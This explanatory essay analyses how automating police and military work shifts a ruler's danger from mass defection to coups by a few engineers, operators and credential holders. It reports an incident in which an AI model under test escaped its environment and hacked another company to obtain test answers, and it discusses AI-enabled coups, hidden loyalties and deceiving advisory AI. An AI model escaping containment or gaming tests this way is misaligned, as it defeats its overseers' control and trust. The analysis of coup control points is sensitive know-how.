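# Mass defection and insider coups when a ruler automates internal security

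## Why does a ruler have to fear both the crowd and the guards?

A ruler's own security forces can bring the ruler down through mass defection or an insider coup. In a mass defection, so many rank-and-file police and soldiers refuse orders, desert or change sides that the ruler can no longer repress a crowd. In an insider coup, people inside the state try to remove the ruler illegally. The insiders of interest here are those who command, operate or maintain the security forces. Cameras, facial recognition, drones and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems can take over part of the work of police and soldiers, so the ruler needs fewer people to control a population. But some people still have to run these systems, and each of them may hold more power than an ordinary soldier did. Automation may therefore reduce the risk of mass defection while raising the risk of an insider coup.

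### Why repression takes people

Governing by force is labour-intensive. Officers have to follow suspects, read letters, stand at checkpoints, make arrests and clear crowds from public squares. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's state security service, had almost 100,000 regular employees and, by some accounts, between 500,000 and two million informants, in a country of about 16 million. In their 2020 essay *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, the political scientists Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright point out that few dictatorships could copy this, because it meant training thousands of agents and keeping them loyal. According to figures they cite, East Germany had one spy for every 66 citizens, and North Korea has one security employee or informant for every 40. Iraq under Saddam Hussein had one for every 5,090, and Chad under Hissène Habré one for every 10,000.

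In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik observes that dictators rarely control enough resources to govern alone, so they rule with allies, including the generals in charge of repression. No court can enforce the promises the ruler and these allies make to each other, and either side can resort to violence. Svolik says the ruler therefore faces two separate problems, controlling the majority excluded from power and sharing power with the people who help control that majority.

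Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceauşescu, is the standard example of a ruler whose enforcers stopped obeying him. In 1989, after nearly a decade of severe shortages, riots broke out in the town of Timişoara. Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn them, but the crowd of roughly 100,000 demanded that he step down. When promising higher salaries did not help, he ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to go on using force. Within three days Ceauşescu was under arrest, and soldiers shot him and his wife after a summary military trial.

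Ghana's president Kwame Nkrumah fell in 1966 without any such crowd. A group of military officers ousted him while he was abroad.

Mass defection takes many more people to bring down a ruler than a coup does. If one platoon refuses to fire on a crowd, the ruler can send another, so only widespread refusal leaves the ruler without defence. A coup can begin with a handful of officers in the right positions, provided that most other units stand aside. Much of the plotters' work is therefore convincing those units that the coup will succeed.

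The second kind of fall reflects what political scientists call the guardianship dilemma: a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow the ruler. Rulers have responded with coup-proofing, which means measures that make insiders less likely to attempt a coup or to succeed at one. They overpay the security services, rotate officers and officials before they can build a following, put relatives and members of their own ethnic group in key commands, and set up rival forces to watch the army. These measures can weaken the army, since officers picked for loyalty over experience tend to be worse soldiers. They also work mainly on commanders, so a well-paid general may stay loyal while the conscripts refuse to fire on a crowd.

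### How autocrats have lost power

Regime insiders have removed far more dictators than crowds have. Svolik listed all 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day and lost it by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He left out natural deaths, elections, votes by ruling bodies and hereditary successions. He could establish how 303 of the leaders lost power. Insiders removed 205 of them, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, about 11 percent, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Coups are still the most common cause when Svolik excludes leaders who lasted less than a year, whose hold on power may have been weak from the start.

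His "coup" category covers removal by any insider, with or without troops, so it includes both Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in the Soviet Union in 1964 and the officers' takeover in Ghana. Coups by people who run the security forces must therefore make up less than 68 percent. In a different dataset of leaders, Archigos, coups account for a lower share, but still more than half, of about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of irregular changes of power.

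The share falls much further when the unit is the regime. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues found that coups ousted roughly a third of the 198 authoritarian regimes that collapsed between 1946 and 2000, about half Svolik's proportion.

The two figures are consistent because a leader can fall while the regime survives. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, define a regime as the rules, written or not, that determine which group can supply leaders and who influences the choice of leaders and policy. After Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, another officer from Sadat's inner circle, took over and the same group kept ruling. After protests drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979, a clerical leadership completely replaced the old elite and established a new autocratic regime. In the nearly 65 years after the Second World War, only about 45 percent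 of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy.

Khrushchev's removal therefore counts as a coup in Svolik's data but not as a collapse in the regime count, because the Communist Party stayed in charge. Some coups do end regimes under the second definition, such as when officers from one ethnic group displace a junta dominated by another. The two counts also have different denominators. A dictatorship that loses an election and hands over power has collapsed as a regime, but Svolik's list excludes its leader, who left by constitutional means. The count of leaders matters more to a ruler, who can lose power even when the party keeps it.

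### The shift toward protests, and the return of coups

Totals that begin in the 1940s obscure a shift from coups towards protests after the Cold War. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues calculate that coups ended about a third of the regimes that collapsed between 1946 and 2000, while protests ended about 16 percent. For 2001 to 2017, they put the share that fell to coups at around 9 percent. They also count 44 regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017. Protests unseated ten of these, or 23 percent, and another 19 lost power through elections, many of which followed mass protest campaigns.

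Leaders show the same trend as regimes. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street* presents an extension of Svolik's data to 2012, in which the share of autocrats ousted by revolt rose from 4 percent to 12 percent after the Cold War. Of those who lost power from 2010 to 2012, during the Arab Spring, a quarter were ousted by revolt. These percentages probably also include leaders who left by ordinary means, which would explain why they start so far below Svolik's 11 percent. In *The Foreign Policy Essay*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think that the changed agendas of Western powers almost certainly helped to reduce coups. They also note that military regimes fell from 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 to less than 10 percent when they wrote, in the years after the Arab Spring.

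The trend should be read cautiously because nine percent of some 44 collapses is about four regimes, and a few more or fewer would change it. Coups may also have become rare because coup-proofing worked, in which case a ruler who relaxed it in response might make them more common again.

Coups became more common again after 2017. Seydou Ouattara, in allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), lists military takeovers since 2020 in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Niger and Gabon, and two in Burkina Faso. Officers also took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025. Datasets that cover a longer period define coups in different ways. Powell and Thyne still update the list they introduced in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). They count illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive, and they code an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power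 for at least seven days. *coups and regimes*, which tabulates their data, has 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* also includes conspiracies that were never carried out. Its registry holds 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies.

Neither total can be compared directly with the counts of fallen autocrats, because both include coups against elected governments. Niger has had coup attempts against both elected and unelected rulers since 2023. That year General Abdourahamane Tchiani, commander of the presidential guard, overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. On 29 August 2026 soldiers fought forces loyal to Tchiani's junta across the capital for several hours before the government regained control, and Powell and Thyne added the attempt to their data the same day. In *Niger's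 Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou links the attempt to discontent among junior officers and frontline troops, who bear the burden of a war against jihadist groups and have little say in how the junta fights it. Soldiers at the Termit garrison had already mutinied in 2025 over living conditions and short supplies, and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate.

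Protest has not faded in the meantime. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* describes a wave of youth-led movements in 2025, in countries including Indonesia, Kenya, Madagascar and Peru, some of which toppled governments. In Madagascar the crowd and the guards acted together. After weeks of demonstrations, an army unit called CAPSAT mutinied and seized the capital, and its colonel, Michael Randrianirina, became president. Researchers who code the data must judge whether to count such a fall as a protest or a coup, and every percentage in this literature depends on judgements of that kind. The overlap also matters to rulers, because a large protest gives plotting officers an opportunity to act, and if other units are already refusing orders, the plotters can see that few will fight for the ruler.

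### What partial automation replaces

Kendall-Taylor and colleagues argue that as threats have changed, autocrats who once concentrated on coup-proofing have turned toward preventing mass mobilisation, increasingly with digital tools. Steven Feldstein, a scholar of digital repression at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave a reason in a 2023 interview with J.J. Gould. He said that AI for repression can be expensive to develop, but relying wholly on old-fashioned security forces requires more resources and carries more political risk.

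The result so far is a partially automated security force, in which machines do much of the watching, deciding or coercing, while people still command, operate and maintain them. How much this changes the ruler's position depends on which tasks the machines take over.

Surveillance is the easiest part of internal security to automate. Software can read text messages and social media posts and track people's movements, whereas the Stasi needed officers at the post office and informants in the workplace to do this. Identification has since been automated too. A Reuters review of more than 2,000 Russian court cases, described in Gould's interview, found that the authorities had used security cameras and facial recognition in the arrests of hundreds of people. At first they used the system to find people who had already joined demonstrations. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022,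 they began using it to intercept protesters on their way to demonstrations.

Part of patrolling is being present and checking who goes by, and fixed equipment can do some of that. In Xinjiang, the region of western China where the government has detained more than a million Uighurs, gates with facial recognition surround whole neighbourhoods, and the software determines who may pass and whom the police will detain on sight. Drones and ground robots could make the same checks on streets without gates.

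Using force is the task that matters most for mass defection, and in these examples people still do it. Feldstein describes predictive policing in Xinjiang as the work of tens of thousands of security officers who act on the system's output. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues find that dictatorships that increase digital repression also tend to increase torture and killing. The software helps select the victims, but officers still have to go after them. A ruler with such a system may face fewer crowds because the police can stop organisers early, but the ruler still needs large numbers of people willing to confront any crowd that forms. Only machines that could block, gas or shoot protesters themselves would remove that need.

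Even then, people would still have a lot to do. Commanders choose the targets and give the orders. Operators draw up the watch lists, set how close a match must be before the system raises an alarm, and direct the drones. Engineers maintain the cameras, networks and servers and install new software, often with help from foreign suppliers. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues note that a government can get started by buying the technology and training a small group of officials to use it. These commanders, operators and engineers are the controllers of the automated force. They are far fewer than the Stasi's employees were, but the force does not work without them.

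## What is the argument that automation exchanges one danger for the other?

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A ruler can repress a population only if many people cooperate, and any of them can refuse.
2. Machines reduce the number of people whose cooperation the ruler needs.
3. Each of the people who remain, the controllers, has power over a larger share of the force.
4. The ruler cannot easily replace the controllers.
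5. The ruler cannot easily supervise them.
6. Therefore the main danger to the ruler shifts from refusal by many enforcers to betrayal by a few controllers.

### Which steps are matters of fact

The claim that repression needs cooperation is empirical, and history supports it, since every regime so far has used people to watch, arrest and shoot. Whether machines reduce the number of people needed is also an empirical question. So far, they have reduced it much more in surveillance than in the use of force.

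Each controller has a larger share of an automated force partly because there are fewer controllers. Suppose machines directed by 100 operators take over the work of 10,000 riot police. The average person's share of the force rises from 0.01 percent to 1 percent. But individual shares can differ greatly from the average. An operator who flies a few drones over one district has little power over the rest of the force, while an engineer who can update the software on every drone has power over all of it. That engineer occupies a control point, a position from which one person or a small team can affect a large share of the force. The number of control points depends on the force's design.

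However, if the ruler loses control once half the force stops working, 5,000 of the riot police would have to refuse, but only 50 of the operators. Having fewer people therefore protects a ruler from refusal only if those people are easier to keep loyal. They may well be, because a ruler can vet a hundred operators one by one and pay them generously, and they work at screens, away from a crowd that might include their neighbours. But the argument depends on this assumption about how operators would behave.

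Whether controllers are hard to supervise and replace is also an empirical question. If they were easy to supervise, the ruler would notice disloyalty in time to act, and if they were easy to replace, the ruler could dismiss a controller at the first sign of it.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow, because they establish only that controllers would have the opportunity to betray the ruler, not how often they would take it. Controllers who could bring down the ruler may not want to. A coup also needs someone to take over and other armed units that stand aside, and an engineer who disables the cameras does not gain an army or a claim to the presidency by doing so.

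### Rulers who no longer have to pay their enforcers

Heather Roff argued for the first part of the argument in a 2016 post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. While most of the debate about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, concerned their use in war, Roff asked what authoritarian rulers might do with them at home.

Roff started from a theory by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues about how leaders survive. In this theory, the selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. Leaders keep the coalition loyal with money, jobs and status. Roff reasoned that autonomous weapons, linked to systems that track and recognise people, could do the work of a large police force or militia. The ruler would not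 have to pay the weapons or worry about them becoming dissatisfied, and could also use them to intimidate coalition members who would otherwise expect rewards.

One objection is that leaders need large institutions, whose members want something in return for their support. Roff accepted this but replied that every system of oppression so far has relied on people, so past experience may be a poor guide to one that does not. The post is more cautious about whether such a ruler would survive an uprising, which would depend on the type of regime, its technology and its access to foreign aid and free resources.

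Roff did not discuss who would program, repair and direct the weapons. A commenter on the post came closer to this question by imagining riot-control robots that still need much remote human supervision. The operators would be unarmed and fewer than the police they replaced. They would work in a few buildings, where a handful of armed loyalists could manage many of them, and digital records would make them easier to supervise. The commenter agreed that machines reduce the number of people a ruler needs, but expected the ruler to control the remaining people more closely.

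This is a good objection for operators, because a supervisor can compare the order an operator received with the record of where the robot went. Engineers are harder to check, because a supervisor may not understand what a software change does, and the engineers may maintain the records themselves. The armed loyalists are also a problem, because they are a small guard with physical control of the people who run the force. The ruler therefore faces the guardianship dilemma again inside the control room.

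### What soldiers' refusal does for the ruler

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their work. They argue that a state's security apparatus keeps the government tied to human interests in two ways. Its members can overthrow a government that harms too many of the people they are recruited from, or stand by while others do. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as an organisation. Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to weaken both checks.

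The exchange argument matches Kulveit and colleagues' view of refusal but not their view of overthrow. They think governments will find automation attractive because AI systems, if successfully controlled, do not build independent power bases, take bribes or defy authority out of conviction. That may be true of the machines, but the people who control them can still do all of these things. Which official ends up in command matters a great deal to the ruler, but it matters little for Kulveit and colleagues' main concern, which is what ordinary citizens lose.

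Soldiers' willingness to refuse orders also restrains would-be plotters, which gives the ruler a reason to value it. The essay *liberty by design* points out that most soldiers would not fire on civilians even under a direct order. This limits a commander's ability to commit atrocities or use the troops for a coup. With a fully automated army, a commander could seize power without persuading any soldiers. A colonel planning an ordinary coup has to tell some of the captains, any of whom may inform on the colonel. If machines obey whoever holds the command codes, far fewer people need to know about the plan. The danger of a coup could therefore rise even if every engineer were easy to replace.

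*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) applies similar reasoning to companies that use their most advanced AI systems internally before releasing them. A traditional coup requires many conspirators, but a small group with highly advanced AI might manage alone. Possible plotters include people with privileged access, people who gained access without permission, and the AI itself. Governments have little oversight of what these systems can do, so a plot could advance quickly and in secret.

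Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this reasoning furthest in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Like Roff, they start from the premise that even dictators rely on others to keep power, and they argue that advanced AI would remove this constraint. A very small group, or even one person, could then stage a coup, including in an established democracy. Since some past coups needed only a few battalions, control of a fraction of an automated army might be enough.

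Forethought's researchers worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects. In many of their scenarios, a ruler escapes legal limits on power by replacing soldiers with machines that obey only the ruler. A ruler could read the report as a reason to automate. But the ruler could also be the victim, because the executives or officials who supply the machines might build in a hidden loyalty to themselves. These scenarios assume AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and that can control robots able to fully replace soldiers. The report therefore applies more to a fully automated force than to one that still needs people to run it.

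### The digital praetorians

*The AI Autocrat*, a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay by the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier, states the argument most clearly. It opens with an editor who ran onto the set of a Russian newscast in 2022 with an anti-war sign, and contrasts her with the AI-generated presenters that the Russian network RT has since put on air, which will never stage such a protest.

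The example reflects the loyalty-competence trade-off, which Gunitsky (2026) explains at more length in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* Dictators need police officers, censors, analysts and officials, but the most capable are also the most dangerous. A general who wins wars is well placed to start a coup. Many dictators have therefore preferred loyal but mediocre people, and their states have governed badly and coped poorly with crises as a result.

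AI appears to offer two ways out, which Gunitsky, in a separate academic paper, calls "agency alignment via monitoring" and "agency alignment via substitution". "Agency" here refers to the principal-agent problem, which arises when someone delegates work to a person who has different interests and often knows more about the work. With monitoring, the ruler keeps the subordinates and has software watch them. The software might flag a change in a local official's spending or meetings, without relying on informants who have their own interests. With substitution, a machine does the job, so no subordinate is left to betray the ruler.

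Substitution, unlike monitoring, reduces the number of people whose cooperation the ruler needs. A ruler who monitors 10,000 police officers still depends on 10,000 people who might refuse to act against a crowd. Monitoring could make refusal less likely, for example by identifying wavering officers before a crisis or by making it risky for them to talk to one another. But it could also fail during the crisis, because knowing that half the police are wavering does not make them obey. Monitoring also requires engineers, as substitution does, so a ruler who chooses monitoring alone may take on the new danger of an insider coup and keep much of the old danger of mass defection.

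According to Gunitsky, AI systems will need a small staff of engineers and data scientists to build, maintain and retrain them, at least for the foreseeable future. A dictator who automates to escape unreliable people therefore depends on a much smaller and less transparent group of them. He and Schneier call these people the digital praetorians, after the Praetorian Guard, which protected the Roman emperors and by the second century was selling the throne to the highest bidder. The engineers could decide which warnings reach the ruler, or help a rival by letting the systems fail. Gunitsky compares this to the fall of Nero, whom the guard did not have to kill because it could abandon him for someone else.

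Gunitsky argues that engineers are hard to replace even though a system may need only a few of them. A regime cannot know in advance which engineers it will need and cannot train new ones quickly, so it has to retain the whole talent pool. He cites the privileges that Russia gave its technology workers after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. These privileges are weak evidence about digital praetorians, because a country at war also needs programmers for its banks, telephone networks and arms industry. If the regime keeps a large pool, however, it can replace any one engineer fairly easily, and the serious danger comes from losing many at once or from a person whose knowledge of a system nobody else has.

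Many autocracies will not have such a pool. Gunitsky notes that most of them cannot build frontier AI systems and will have to rent them, so some digital praetorians will work for foreign companies under foreign law. In June 2026, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the US government lifted the controls at the end of the month. A foreign supplier is unlikely to seize power, but it can stop providing the service, and the ruler cannot conscript its staff.

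Research on ordinary public administration lends some support to the claim that controllers are hard to supervise. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) treats public agencies' use of AI as a principal-agent problem. Most deep learning systems are so opaque that even administrators with technical training struggle to audit them, and reliance on outside vendors further reduces the agency's control. The paper is concerned with software that departs from its intended goal, not with disloyal engineers, but if supervisors cannot work out why a system failed, an engineer can pass off sabotage as a malfunction. The paper relates the problem to the competence-control dilemma in political science, in which a government has less control over a more competent agent. A ruler who automates to escape the trade-off between loyalty and competence may therefore face it again with the engineers.

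### The last mile

Jie (Jason) Lian, a political scientist at Harvard, disputes the claim that machines have freed rulers from their enforcers. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, Lian (2026) accepts that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance but argues that "seeing is not enforcing". The title borrows a term from telecommunications and logistics for the final, often expensive stretch between a network and the customer's door. Here it means the step from identifying someone to jailing them. Rulers still need people for that step, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey.

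Surveillance can even create more work for them. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, which Lian co-wrote earlier in 2026, describes the difficulty of setting the threshold at which a system labels someone a risk. A low threshold catches more of the regime's opponents but also more innocent people, which provokes a backlash. Raising it avoids some of the backlash but leaves real opponents free.

Suppose that 1,000 of a city's five million adults are organising against the regime. A system that flags 90 percent of the organisers and 1 percent of everyone else would list 900 organisers and about 50,000 other people. Someone would have to question, detain or at least visit all of them. A stricter system that flags 50 percent of the organisers and 0.1 percent of everyone else would list 500 organisers and about 5,000 other people. The police would have much less work, but 500 organisers would remain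 free to gather a crowd.

If rulers still need as many enforcers as before, automation adds the danger from controllers without removing the danger from police and soldiers. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues find that torture and killing tend to rise along with digital repression, which fits Lian's view better than the idea that software replaces the police.

However, the risk of mass defection depends on what the ruler asks enforcers to do, as well as how many there are. Officers who arrest one organiser at home do not face the choice that Romanian soldiers faced in 1989, when they could see how large the crowd was and that other units were hesitating. Surveillance that makes such confrontations rarer therefore reduces the risk, even if the ruler employs just as many police.

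### Where the authors disagree

| Source | Does the ruler still need many enforcers? | Who could still bring the ruler down? |
|---|---|---|
| Roff | Not with autonomous weapons | Possibly a popular uprising |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Fewer as automation advances | The security apparatus and the public, but with growing difficulty |
| Forethought | Not once AI can replace soldiers and officials | A small group that controls the AI |
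| Gunitsky and Schneier | Fewer, if machines replace subordinates | The engineers who run the systems |
| Lian | Yes | Enforcers who defect or disobey |

Some of these differences arise because Lian writes about systems that watch people and Roff about weapons that attack them, so both could be right. Automation fully exchanges one danger for the other only if the machines can use force but cannot maintain themselves.

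Kulveit and colleagues disagree more directly with Gunitsky and Schneier, because they can reach opposite conclusions about coups when considering the same automated force. The disagreement depends on whether the ruler is the one who controls the force. Automation weakens the threat of overthrow if the ruler's orders reach the machines without passing through anyone who could alter or block them. If the orders have to pass through commanders and engineers, those people become the threat instead.

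Gunitsky and Forethought's researchers also disagree about how long the engineers will be necessary. Gunitsky expects them to remain necessary for the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent AI researcher who told him in the summer of 2026 that the systems would soon be fully autonomous. Forethought's researchers think that a successful plotter could eventually replace even loyal supporters with AI, and would then have a more stable hold on power than any ruler before. On that view, a ruler who trades the danger of mass defection for that of an insider coup might face the second danger only for a time.

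*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term because governments have no effective way to punish or motivate autonomous AI agents, which could break the law or work against the regime. An AI agent has nothing to lose that compares to the prison sentence a ruler can threaten a disloyal engineer with. The article also predicts that AI will increase the number of redundant and disaffected citizens, so the danger from crowds would grow as well.

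There is already some evidence that AI agents can go beyond what their operators want. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test got out of its isolated environment and broke into another company's systems to get the answers to a hacking test, an incident Schneier has written about. This had no political aim, but even that kind of unreliability would give a ruler a reason to keep engineers who can detect and correct it. The more often the machines misbehaved, the more the ruler would depend on those engineers.

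## Which people could turn, withhold or blind an automated force?

A disloyal controller could turn an automated force against the ruler, for example by sending armed drones to surround the palace. The controller could also withhold the force, stopping it from acting for the ruler so that a crowd can walk up to the palace gates unopposed. Or the controller could blind it by corrupting what the ruler sees, perhaps by keeping the crowd off the palace's screens until it is too late to respond.

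Turning the force is the hardest, because the machines have to accept the plotter's orders and keep accepting them while the ruler's staff try to regain control. Withholding it only requires disabling something essential. Blinding it takes more care, because the false information has to look plausible, but the machines can keep obeying the ruler throughout. Only turning the force gives the controller an army. After withholding or blinding it, the controller still needs a crowd, a general or a foreign power to overthrow the ruler.

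In practice the acts overlap, because machines that obey every order can still attack the wrong people if someone feeds them false data. Forethought's researchers expect AI systems to have less context than people by default and to be easier to fool, for instance about recent events. A data officer who could make the ruler's bodyguards look like intruders might therefore turn part of the force without giving it an order. Plotters may also want to blind people other than the ruler. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack the AI system that most of the military uses for advice so that it tells everyone the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Loyal units that believe this have little reason to fight.

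### Command as a network

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges 2026), an article for Forethought, describes an army as a network of nodes. Each node receives an order from above, breaks it into smaller orders and passes these down. "Take and hold this island" becomes orders to steer a ship to certain coordinates, prepare the landing craft and engage a particular target. A general controls the force only because the people below carry out their orders faithfully. They can also question an order, carry it out slowly or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. Torges calls this independence a safety valve, because the people below do not automatically follow if someone high in the network goes rogue.

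Automation removes this independence from the bottom up. In the US Air Force's plans for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the crew of one plane directs a handful of autonomous drones, replacing human wingmen who could have hesitated or refused. The next step is a lead drone that receives a goal, such as suppressing the air defences in one sector, and divides the work among a swarm. The human then gives orders only to the lead drone. Armies could in principle repeat this step until a single person commanded a fully autonomous network, and anyone who compromised that position would control the entire force. Torges argues that the risk rises well before this point. It depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of the force, and by default that number falls with every human removed from the chain of command.

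A plot among operators is easier to keep secret when each operator controls more machines. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 machines, and control of 500 would decide a struggle for the capital. If 100 operators run ten machines each, a plot needs 50 of them. If five operators run 200 machines each, it needs three. Suppose also that one operator starts the plot, and that each colleague approached has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. The plot of three requires two approaches and has an 81 percent chance of staying secret, while the plot of 50 requires 49 approaches and has a chance of about 0.6 percent.

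A smaller group of operators also has an advantage for the ruler. Suppose each operator has a 10 percent chance of being willing to betray the ruler. Among 100 operators with 10 machines each, there will almost certainly be some traitors, probably about ten, but they will control only about 100 machines. With five operators running 200 machines each, there is a 59 percent chance that none is a traitor. However, traitors are more likely to control at least 500 machines in the smaller group. That would take three of the five operators, and the chance is a little under 1 percent. It would take 50 of the 100, and the chance is practically zero. Cutting the number of operators makes a minor betrayal less likely but a decisive one more likely. These figures assume that operators decide independently. Five people who work in the same room and share the same grievances may not, which would make a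 decisive betrayal more likely than calculated here.

Operators matter even when the plot starts above them. A general who orders the machines to seize the palace must trust 50 of the 100 operators to go along in order to control 500 machines, and 51 refusals would keep the general below that number. The general would need only three operators if there were five, and nobody's cooperation if there were none.

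Counting operators can still mislead, because an engineer who can update every machine controls a decisive share of them however many operators there are. The important group is therefore the smallest one, anywhere in the system, that can affect enough of the machines. This group differs for each kind of betrayal. The people who could withhold or blind the force may be outside the chain of command, for example at the telephone company.

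The share of a force needed for a coup can also be very small. Forethought's report lists coups by about 150 soldiers in Gabon in 1964, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and only ten in Ghana in 1981. These soldiers controlled almost none of their countries' armies, but the rest did not stop them. Forethought's researchers list possible reasons for such inaction, including fear of bloodshed, intimidation of key people and confusion about what was happening. So human armies are less safe from small plots than Torges's contrast with automated ones suggests. In an automated force, a plotter might not need to rely on inaction. Forethought's researchers point out that an attacker could disable some machines and seize others. An attacker who could switch off 950 of the 1,000 machines would need to turn only some of the remaining 50.

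### How many machines one person runs

The number of operators per machine has fallen quickly. Two people, a pilot and a sensor operator, control each MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone flown by the US Air Force. In Ukraine, one operator now supervises several drones at once, according to Fink and Westlake (2026) in *NATO Drones*. Software works out which drone is best placed to continue the mission, and the operator confirms the target and decides whether to attack. Fink and Westlake, who develop such systems themselves, say that software from one company, Swarmer, has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but they do not give the number of drones per operator.

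Manufacturers elsewhere are also developing systems that let one operator control several drones. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports flight trials of one in which the drones work together, and Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* covers a similar demonstration by an Israeli company.

The highest figures come from China. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) reports that in January 2026 state television showed a test by the National University of Defence Technology and said a single soldier could control more than 200 drones. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) reports that the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation claims one person can control a swarm of 96. At these ratios, the 1,000 machines in the example would need between five and eleven people.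 But the figures come from demonstrations by organisations with a reason to impress, and controlling a swarm is easier over a test range than over a city full of protesters.

Police forces are further behind. Some send a drone to an emergency call before officers arrive. Lawrence (2026), in *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*, reports that Adam Bry, head of the drone maker Skydio, thinks more reliable and autonomous aircraft could let police expand these programmes without adding an operator for every drone. Bry presents this as a change for the next generation, which suggests that one operator per drone is still common.

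Driverless taxis offer better figures from everyday use. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for about every 43 vehicles. The agents advise a car when it needs help but do not drive it, so they have less power over it than a drone operator has over a drone.

Rules can keep the number of operators higher than the technology requires. Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three driverless vehicles, partly because they feared taxi drivers would lose their jobs, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. They have since loosened the requirement. A ruler could set a similar minimum for police machines. Torges expects competition between states to push armies to automate more, because a country whose rival automates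 may feel forced to match it. A force used only against the country's own citizens faces less of this pressure, so its ruler has more freedom to keep extra operators.

How often the machines need help matters as much as the ratio. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven driverless-vehicle companies answered questions from US senator Ed Markey, but none disclosed how often their remote staff intervene. A fleet that needs help once a day can run for hours after its remote staff walk out, while one that needs help every few minutes will soon stop. The same would be true of police robots, so a ruler facing a possible strike or uprising would want to know how often they need help.

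The number of people on duty also understates how many hold the job. Filling one position around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours a week, so keeping five operators on duty requires a staff of at least 21, all of whom the ruler has to vet. Plotters need only wait for a shift when three of the five operators are on their side.

### The control points

Governments rarely publish how many people hold sensitive positions in their security forces, so the numbers and times in the table are rough judgements. They are for a force that covers a large city or a small country.

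| Control point | Turn? | Withhold? | Blind? | People who hold it | How visible is a betrayal? | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Yes | Yes | In part | One to a few | Turning is obvious, but delay can look like caution | Hours, if a deputy is loyal |
| Operators | Their own machines | Their own machines | Their own area | Tens to hundreds | High, if someone independent keeps the records | Days to weeks |
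| Holders of credentials | Often | Yes | Often | A handful | A lockout is obvious, but misuse of access may not be | Days, or longer if nobody else has access |
| Software engineers | Yes, with preparation | Yes | Yes | A few to dozens | Low until the software fails | Months |
| Sensor and data staff | Indirectly | In part | Yes | Dozens | Low | Weeks to months |
| Communications and power staff | Rarely | Yes | Yes, by cutting feeds | Dozens or more, with a few at key sites | An outage is obvious, but its cause may not be | Days to weeks |
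| Outside suppliers | Possibly | Yes | Possibly | A few companies | A cut-off is obvious, but tampering is not | Months to years |

A commander can turn the force against the ruler most directly, because the machines are built to accept the commander's orders. Today's military AI systems only follow instructions, as Forethought's researchers note, and the human operators are responsible for making sure the instructions are legal. If a ruler removed the operators and left the machines as they were, nobody would check whether the orders were legal. The ruler could name a new commander within hours, but this would help only if the machines stopped obeying the old one.

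Of all the controllers, operators are the most like ordinary soldiers, because each has a limited number of machines and many people can learn the job. Their power depends a great deal on what the machines do when an operator does nothing. In the Ukrainian arrangement that Fink and Westlake describe, a drone attacks only after the operator confirms the target, so an operator can withhold force by not confirming. If the machines attacked unless someone stopped them, an operator who objected would have to intervene openly. A ruler worried about refusal would prefer the second design, but it would also let a rogue commander's orders go through unless someone stopped them.

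### People with access

Credentials are the passwords, keys and permissions that let people log in to a system, give it orders or change who else may do so. The staff who manage them may be low-ranking and have no authority over the police, but they can lock a general out of the system.

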